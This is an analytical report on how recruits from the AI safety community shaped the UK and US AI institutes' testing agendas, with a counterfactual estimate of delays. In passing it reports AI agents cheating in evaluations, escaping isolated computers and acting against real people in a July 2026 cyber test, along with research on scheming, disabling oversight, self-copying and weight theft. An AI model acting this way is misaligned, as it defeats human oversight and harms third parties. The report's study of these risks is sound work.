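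Leaders also disagree about which threats are likely. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving described a spectrum from risks that already exist to those that have yet to appear. When developers agree on a threat and have built defences against it, as with biological misuse, testers can attack those defences. Irving acknowledged "wide disagreement" about whether loss of control is plausible at all. A leader's beliefs therefore matter more with loss of control, because someone has to take the threat seriously before there is much evidence for it.

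A partnership can continue after the people who arranged it leave. The Center for AI Safety was one of the taskforce's partners in 2023, and two years later the AI Security Institute was taking part in a panel with it on the safety of AI agents, according to the institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

Recruits' influence is easiest to trace in methods. The AI Security Institute published a sketch of a safety case based on debate, Irving's best-known idea, according to one of its job adverts. Chris Summerfield came from cognitive neuroscience, which relies heavily on experiments with people, as does the institute's research on how AI influences users. But the team studying autonomous AI borrowed fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. This method works backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it.

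### Other influences on the agenda

Ministers set the broad limits of what the institute would test. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, the UK government promised that it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In January 2024 the institute advertised for people to lead its tests of cyber misuse and loss of control, according to WiredGov. Hogarth announced the hiring of Irving and Summerfield in February, so the idea of testing for loss of control did not come from them, but it could have come from earlier recruits or partners such as Apollo Research.

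Staff also influenced, to some extent, what ministers wanted. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, defended work on dangers from AI models themselves by citing the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report, and the institute provided its secretariat. Irving recalled that, within days of starting, he advised on the wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

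Security agencies led the institute to focus more on misuse. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body, on dangerous science. These organisations would have wanted such tests whoever ran the institute.

Companies determined what testers could access. Staff at the institute were interested in "control", meaning ways to keep an AI system in check even if it works against its operators, before any developer had such protections in place. When they began researching it, they had to build imitations and attack those. The most realistic tests became possible only after OpenAI and Anthropic deployed monitoring systems for this purpose. By July 2026 the institute was testing companies' real monitors.

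The models also changed. They were much better at cyberattacks in 2026 than in 2023, and that alone gave testers good reason to spend more time on cyberattacks.

### From four areas to a longer agenda

The AI Security Institute had four testing areas in February 2024. By May 2025, when it published *Our Research Agenda*, these had grown into six kinds of risk, along with research on safeguards, control and alignment.

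| Area in February 2024 | Related work in May 2025 | Senior researcher linked to it | Government partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime | None named | Cyber security centre, defence laboratory, Home Office |
| Societal impacts | Human influence, societal resilience | Chris Summerfield | None named |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | Geoffrey Irving | None named |
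| Safeguards | Safeguards | Yarin Gal | Cyber security centre |

The links between recruits' backgrounds and what was tested differ in strength. Hogarth hired Summerfield specifically to lead the societal impacts work. Irving helped set up the safety case team, which later split into several teams, but he may not have run the tests of autonomous systems. Gal was a research director and worked on AgentHarm, which the institute used to test models' safeguards before release.

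Work on misuse had the most government partners but no research leader as prominent as the other three. By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. It also paired hacking experts with AI specialists to find the limits of what models could do. The safety community's recruits may have improved this work through better elicitation, but the government would have wanted it done even without them.

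The institute's tests of autonomous systems had the clearest link to the safety community. It had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One task tested whether the model could secretly steal model weights while doing a legitimate job. A testing team staffed only by hackers and weapons experts might not have built these tasks so early.

Officials without a background in AI research also shaped the programme. Nate Burnikell, for example, set the institute's research strategy at one stage, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

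### How the work was divided

The institute has not published staff numbers for each area, but its blog gives a rough idea of its output. The AI Security Institute listed 97 posts from February 2024 to October 2026, 25 of them from before its renaming in February 2025. A rough classification by title and summary gives this split:

| Main subject | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 14 |
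| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 17 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Methods, tools and general news | 19 | 27 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Only six of the early posts were about loss of control and alignment, misuse, society or safeguards, far too few to compare with later ones. Of the 45 posts on these subjects after the renaming, 38% were about loss of control and alignment, 31% misuse, 18% society and 13% safeguards.

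Loss of control's lead over misuse depends on a few blog posts. Of the 17 posts on loss of control, two concerned the July 2026 incident in the institute's own cyber test, and two others covered agents that cheated in tests or escaped from isolated computers. Without those four, misuse would lead by 14 posts to 13. The institute also keeps much of its work on biology and chemistry secret, and its published agenda gave no details of it, so misuse probably took a larger share of staff time than of blog posts.

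Grant money went much more heavily to alignment. The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. An earlier scheme on AI's effects on systems such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets funded 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. Alignment therefore received at least 87% of the two schemes' combined funding. That share excludes the Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 to each project on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

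The £27 million is an imperfect guide to the institute's own priorities because outsiders contributed to it. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and other contributors included Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian government's institute and several philanthropic funders interested in AI safety. Outsiders would have been less likely to pay for the institute's secret weapons-related tests. The money also supported research into making AI safe, not tests of new models.

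Not all of the grants went to established alignment researchers. More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. The 60 winning projects included one led by economists at Yale and MIT and another by researchers at Stanford who wanted to make AI training more predictable. People from the safety community probably influenced what the grants were about more than who received them.

### The institute's criticism of research on scheming

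*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Scheming is one of the safety community's main concerns. All 12 authors worked at the UK institute.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compared studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and some researchers thought a breakthrough was near. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim may also have been signing almost at random until he got food.

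Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming had similar weaknesses. It relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper comparison conditions and described models' behaviour in terms of human thoughts and wishes. In one experiment, Apollo Research, which had been the taskforce's partner on loss of control, told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight system. Such a test can show that a model is able to scheme, but it is weaker evidence that the model tends to do so without encouragement.

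The paper argued that the possible harm was serious enough to deserve better science. Still, it shows that staff from other fields could publicly challenge the safety community's research while working at an institute that had hired many people from that community.

The institute kept testing for this kind of behaviour after the paper appeared. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them unreleased. In April 2026 it described methods for working out when and why models act against users' wishes. These methods resemble the careful comparison the paper had asked for, though there is no evidence that the paper prompted them. In July 2026, agents in the institute's cyber test acted against real people and organisations, which made it harder to argue that such behaviour appeared only in artificial experiments.

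### What changed after the 2025 renamings

The British institute's stated aims changed when it was renamed in February 2025, but Hogarth, Irving and Leung all stayed. Comparing its work before and after is therefore a useful test of whether the recruits' interests or ministers' wishes were the main influence. The work should have changed little if it was the recruits' interests, and followed the new aims if it was ministers' wishes.

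Hogarth said in the UK government's announcement that the focus had been on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise to study social harms such as bias. The renaming formally removed bias from the institute's work and added a team on criminal misuse. By July the institute was advertising for someone to lead that work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

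Work on loss of control grew. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute was hiring for its control and alignment teams, and two months later its alignment researchers posted their plans on a forum popular with the safety community. They wrote in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* that no known technical protections would be reliable for systems beyond AGI. Social research also continued. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described a "sharp turn" in British policy but still listed manipulation and effects on society among the subjects the institute had tested.

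The British result therefore fits both explanations. Ministers got the crime team they wanted, and the recruits kept and expanded their work on loss of control. Kyle had explicitly approved that work in his letter, so ministers and recruits were not in conflict over it.

Irving and members of the alignment team left in 2026. From July to October that year, five of the institute's 16 blog posts were about loss of control, including the two on its own incident. Work on the subject evidently no longer depended on those who had left, although they may have trained or hired some of the people who continued it.

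Under its new director, Henry de Zoete, the institute still warned the prime minister in a November letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew how far this would go. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the prime minister's reading of the letter. The institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). By then people well outside the safety community shared such concerns, so the letter is weak evidence of who was on the staff.

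A clearer change in testing priorities followed the American institute's renaming in June 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department had agreed to lead the government's unclassified tests of autonomy and loss of control, and the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had included software and AI development. The institute's current remit from NIST emphasises "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. None of the six teams it listed in September 2026 had loss of control as its stated subject.

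The new remit also required the institute to assess rival countries' models for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the British institute published their joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

Paul Christiano was head of AI safety when the remit changed and stayed for more than a year afterwards. If his beliefs had determined the agenda, loss of control should have remained more prominent, so the administration's wishes evidently had more influence. However, the institute may still have tested for loss of control in secret, and NIST published a post about agents that cheat in evaluations.

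### Whether present harms were crowded out

Critics argue that concern about future catastrophes drew attention away from harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. After Britain renamed its AI testing institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the renamed body had explicitly excluded bias. He pointed to AI scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

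Ministers made that decision, and the institute's safety recruits had worked there for more than a year while bias was in its remit. The timing also suggests a political motive, since Britain joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign an international statement on AI in Paris. Kyle replied that other parts of his department were handling bias through a competition to develop fairer AI and work on AI assurance. Neither was an obvious substitute for testing unreleased frontier models.

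The critics have a better argument in the institute's earlier record. None of the 25 blog titles and summaries from before the renaming mentions bias, even though it was still part of the remit. The underlying reports may have covered bias, but it was not prominent. The institute may therefore have given bias low priority well before ministers removed it from the remit.

Critics could also point to the short role of Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms whom the Frontier AI Taskforce recruited in October 2023. Hogarth announced the end of her role 14 weeks later, writing that this was partly to let her concentrate on her other projects. Summerfield took over leadership of the societal impacts work, and the published research concentrated on persuasion, false information and people's relationships with chatbots. Discrimination might have received more attention under Chowdhury.

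Her departure is weak evidence that the safety community pushed her out. In the same report, Hogarth announced that the role of David Krueger, an alignment researcher, had also ended. No public account describes a dispute over priorities. The institute also did some work on present harms after she left. It studied how chatbots inform or misinform voters, and in February 2026 it published a small study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, though that study did not cover job losses or working conditions.

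In the United States, people sometimes cite a letter that six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, sent to NIST on 14 December 2023. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists them as Frank Lucas, Zoe Lofgren, Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Foushee. The six leaders were worried about how NIST would choose outside groups for AI safety grants and whether those groups' research was good enough.

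The letter noted "significant disagreement" among experts about how to define and measure AI safety, according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted. The letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. RAND was one of NIST's intended grant recipients, according to two unnamed people in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report from the same month. The report did not describe either person as working for NIST.

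The complaint was mainly about fair competition and scientific standards. It does not show that NIST had stopped studying bias or that grants for catastrophic risks had replaced other work. Not all the signatories opposed the new institute. In February 2024, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren joined three other members in asking for $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

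### The case for concentrating on frontier risks

Supporters of the institutes reply that nobody else in government was testing frontier models for these dangers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the British taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. Other researchers and regulators already covered bias. Stanford's HELM project had measured bias in 30 language models by 2022, and Britain's equality regulator could act against unlawful discrimination whether or not AI was involved.

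In 2023, a government that left out biological weapons would have had to rely largely on developers' own tests. That was a strong reason to test for weapons knowledge, but a weaker reason to exclude bias completely. Outside researchers could test released models for discrimination, but they could not demand access to unreleased ones. The institute had early access and could have checked for bias at the same time as weapons knowledge.

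Money need not have determined what the UK institute tested. If a member of staff cost £200,000 a year in total, five people working on bias would have cost £1 million, or 1.5% of the institute's annual £66 million. The time before a model's release was a tighter limit. When staff had only a week or two for a quick test, each extra subject left less staff time and model access for the others. But bias tests that a computer could run and score would have taken much less time than a study with human experts.

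## Estimating the delay without safety-community staff

Without recruits from the safety community, Britain and the United States would probably still have tested unreleased models, but later. A rough calculation puts the American delay at about nine months and the British one at about eight, though help from outside suppliers could have shortened both. Many of the inputs are judgements, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the delay depends on than for giving an exact figure.

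### Delay and lost capacity

Let *R* be the date the real team first met a stated standard, and *A* the date an alternative team would have met it. The delay is

*D* = *A* − *R*

Lost capacity is the gap between the two teams, added up over every month of the delay:

*L* = Σ (*r* − *a*)

Here *r* and *a* are the real and alternative teams' capacity in a given month, measured in testers or completed evaluations. For example, the American institute averaged about two evaluations a month up to May 2026, based on NIST's total, so a nine-month delay with no tests would have meant about 18 fewer evaluations. If the alternative team had stayed smaller after meeting the standard, the loss would have continued beyond the period this sum covers.

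The formula covers only one of three possible outcomes, in which the alternative team would have met the standard later. If that team would never have met it, the delay is infinite, and giving that outcome even a 1% probability makes the average delay infinite too. An estimate therefore needs to state the chance of "never" separately, as in "a 5% chance of never, and otherwise about nine months".

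The third possibility is that the government would have done something different. The security agencies' 2026 benchmark covers only hacking, so its date doesn't show when anyone would have tested for loss of control. A government may also act without relying on tests. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how an intervention by American officials in June 2026 took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days.

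### The standard and the actual dates

A reasonable standard is that a government team tests a frontier model for at least two kinds of dangerous ability, does its own elicitation, and gives the developer the results before the model is released.

Britain had probably met the standard by 6 March 2024. Hogarth announced on 5 February that testing had begun, and the Chancellor confirmed in the March Budget that the institute had evaluated models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024). The results are not public, so outsiders can't check how many risks the first test covered. The United States had met the standard by 22 October 2024, when Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

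A lower standard could eliminate the American delay. The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude models in April 2024, six months before Sonnet's release. If testing any frontier model for one weapons risk were enough, the government would have met the standard that month without the institute. But Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes only nuclear tests, and one of the two models it names was already public.

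The American team also had to wait for testing agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs on 29 August 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024), and Sonnet came out 54 days later. If the institute had hired its testers a few months later, but still before August, the first test might have happened on the same date.

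### Three alternatives for the United States

The table counts delays from 22 October 2024.

| Alternative | Low delay | High delay | Assumed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same institute, hiring only from industry and universities | 3 months | 9 months | 70% |
| National laboratories or intelligence agencies | 4 months | 21 months | 20% |
| Slow growth of NIST's own programmes | 13 months | 30 months | 10% |

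**Same institute.** The British taskforce built its first research team in 11 weeks, by September 2023. The low figure assumes that an institute without its first-choice recruits would have needed one more hiring round of that length. The high figure, nine months, is based on Britain's Incubator for AI, which added 13 people in the ten months to September 2024. At that pace, the taskforce would have needed 17 months, instead of eight, to hire its first 22 researchers. A recruitment pause slowed the Incubator's hiring, so nine months is probably an overestimate.

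American hiring can also be slow. Defense One (2026) reported that Tech Force, a federal programme to recruit cyber specialists, started in December 2025 and had brought in only ten people by late May. At that rate, hiring 22 people would take about a year, three or four months longer than the taskforce needed.

**Laboratories and agencies.** The low figure uses February 2025, when MITRE published its test of hacking skills and the NSA was due to have developed classified ones. The high figure uses 3 August 2026, when the White House announced that the security agencies' framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed when companies would start using the framework. Both dates are generously early, because neither project is known to have tested an unreleased model for two kinds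 of risk.

The low figure for NIST is 13 months, the time from Sonnet's release to the November 2025 report on NIST's ARIA pilot. This is also generous, since ARIA used only harmless tasks. The high figure is based on NIST's newer evaluation platform, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July 2026. Adding the eight and a half months between the appointment of the American institute's first director and Sonnet's release gives April 2027.

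The weights are assumptions. The same institute gets most of the weight because both governments had chosen to build new teams, and losing some candidates would not obviously have changed that. The agencies get 20% partly because officials have considered them since. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible homes for tests of weapons risks, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

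The midpoints of the three ranges are 6, 12.5 and 21.5 months, so the weighted delay is

0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 12.5 + 0.1 × 21.5 = 8.85 months

Using all the low figures gives 4.2 months, and using all the high ones gives 13.5. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Range tried | Weighted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the same institute | 90% to 30% | 7.0 to 12.7 months |
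| Delay at the same institute | 3 to 9 months | 6.8 to 11.0 months |
| Delay at laboratories or agencies | 4 to 21 months | 7.2 to 10.6 months |
| Delay at NIST | 13 to 30 months | 8.0 to 9.7 months |

In the first row, the other two alternatives split the remaining weight two to one, as before. That row changes the result most, so the estimate depends heavily on the political question of whether the government would still have built a new team if it could not hire from the safety community. Someone who is sure it would have should expect a delay of about six months.

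### Britain

Britain's main alternatives were the same institute with other staff and a team led by GCHQ. For the first, the estimated delay remains three to nine months. For GCHQ, the low estimate is eight months, the time from the first British test in March 2024 to the opening that November of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which had GCHQ as a partner. The high estimate is 29 months, which assumes that GCHQ would have been no faster than the American security agencies. Weighting the midpoints of the two ranges at 85% and 15% gives an average delay of 7.9 months, which would move the first British test to about November 2024.

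The British team's technical staff grew by roughly 2.5 people a month, so a team eight months behind would have been about 20 people short. Over eight months, that shortfall would have amounted to 160 person-months of lost work, or about 13 years of one person's work.

If Britain had not run its first test until November 2024, the Americans would not have had British help with Sonnet, so their delay might have been longer than nine months. Other countries might have been later too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten that have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

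### Displaced work and outside suppliers

Some recruits, such as Geoffrey Irving, gave up other safety work when they joined the government. Suppose nine of the 23 British researchers came from the safety community. In eight months they would have done 72 person-months of work in their old jobs. If their former employers replaced half of that, other safety work lost 36 person-months. Subtracting these from the 160 leaves a net benefit of 124 person-months. This correction matters only for judging safety work as a whole. It doesn't change the delay or the 160 person-months of government capacity.

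A team of university researchers or intelligence officers might have shortened the delay by buying tests from METR and the British institute's other partners. If this had saved a third of the time, the American delay would have fallen from about nine months to six.

Some of the test material was already public. Besides the hacking challenges and biology questions, the American tests used public tasks in improving AI models and publicly known ways of getting past safeguards, according to US AISI and UK AISI. An inexperienced team could have used all of these, though the hacking challenges had come out only two months before Sonnet.

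A government that buys tests still needs someone who can tell a good test from a bad one. The time saved by buying also depends on whether the counterfactual removes the community's organisations as well as its members. If it does, METR would not be there to sell tests, and the government would have to rely on companies such as Trail of Bits.

### What the 2026 models would have forced

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was far better at cyberattacks than earlier models, would have pushed governments to act in spring 2026 even if they had had no testers. IFP reported that in the days after its release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force and financial officials summoned the heads of big banks. Axios reported that the NSA was using the model by 19 April, although the Pentagon considered Anthropic a security risk.

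Other countries reacted too. Germany decided on 8 June to create an AI security institute. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

A forecast that leaves out such shocks will overstate the chance of "never". If the US government had started from nothing in April 2026 and taken eight months, as Britain did, it would have run its first test around December, 26 months after Sonnet. That would cut NIST's high figure from 30 months to 26, but the weighted delay only from 8.85 months to 8.65. The shock mainly limits the worst outcomes, because the more likely alternatives would already have been testing by then.

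Even 26 months may be optimistic, because a government that decides to build an institute still has to staff it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) described the German institute's "virtual beginnings" and unsettled scope. In early September, four cities were still competing to host it, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

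The response to a shock might also have drawn on the safety community. In June 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient Giving has funded, launched a fellowship to get technical experts into federal offices quickly. Horizon cited an "urgent shortage" of such staff.

The harm from each month of delay also varies. Being without testers in spring 2026 would probably have been worse than in spring 2024, when models were much weaker. But having testers did not guarantee influence over government decisions. Transformer reported that the US institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's action took it offline, and that the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

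### The first team and hindsight

Others might have built the first testing teams if the safety community's recruits had not. Being first shows only that these teams were the fastest, and once they existed, others had less reason to start their own. In 2024, for example, the Energy Department left tests for loss of control to the Commerce Department, which already had an institute. If Commerce had not had one, the Energy Department's laboratories might have started their own.

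The dates in the scenarios have a related weakness, because they depend partly on when someone asked for the work. The security agencies finished their framework in August 2026, two months after the president ordered it. An earlier order might have produced an earlier framework, so 21 months could be too long. But with the tools and experience they had in 2023, the agencies would surely have needed more than two months.

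Hindsight can make the estimated delay too short or too long. Someone who knows how quickly public evaluation tools spread after 2024 may forget how little a newcomer could borrow in mid-2023. Watching NIST's recent programmes move slowly may lead someone to assume that they would have been just as slow with an urgent order and £100 million. One way to check the estimate is to plan the alternative team using only the people, tools and agreements that existed in June 2023.

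The list of alternatives can also be wrong. Horizon pointed out that the Treasury had very little role in AI policy six months before the president made it one of the leaders of the classified benchmark. Few people in 2025 would have listed it among the possible testers, so an estimate made today may also leave out the agency that would have stepped in.
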